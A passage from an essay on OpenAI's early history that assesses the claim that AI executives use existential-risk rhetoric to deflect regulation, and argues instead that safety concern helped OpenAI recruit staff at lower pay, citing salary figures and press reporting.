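Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). He writes that tobacco companies fought regulation by calling for more research into harms that were already well documented. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe instead, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and the executives look like the only people able to handle the danger. His main example is from March 2023, when Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models but none of them observed it.

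This does not describe 2015 well. OpenAI had no product to regulate, and no law comparable to the European AI Act threatened it. Kayser-Bril himself notes that American government documents from 2016 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, so any attempt by the founders to distract politicians had made little progress. Musk had also been warning about AI in public before he had OpenAI to promote, and he wrote of an existential threat in an email that he had no reason to expect strangers to read. OpenAI left the threat out of its announcement, its best chance of publicity, which a company using fear to sell itself would be unlikely to do.

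A narrower version of the charge, that concern about safety helped OpenAI recruit, fits better. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, reporters for The New Yorker say that calling your own product terrifying is a surprisingly good sales pitch and an even better recruiting pitch. OpenAI needed such a pitch because it could not match its competitors' pay. It first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year and raised this to $275,000 the day after the launch, while one Google researcher it wanted was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. On launch day, Altman reported recruits saying that DeepMind's offers unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. Most of them presumably held that belief sincerely, since they were giving up a good deal of money for it, but it also let OpenAI hire them for far less than Google would have paid for much the same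 work.
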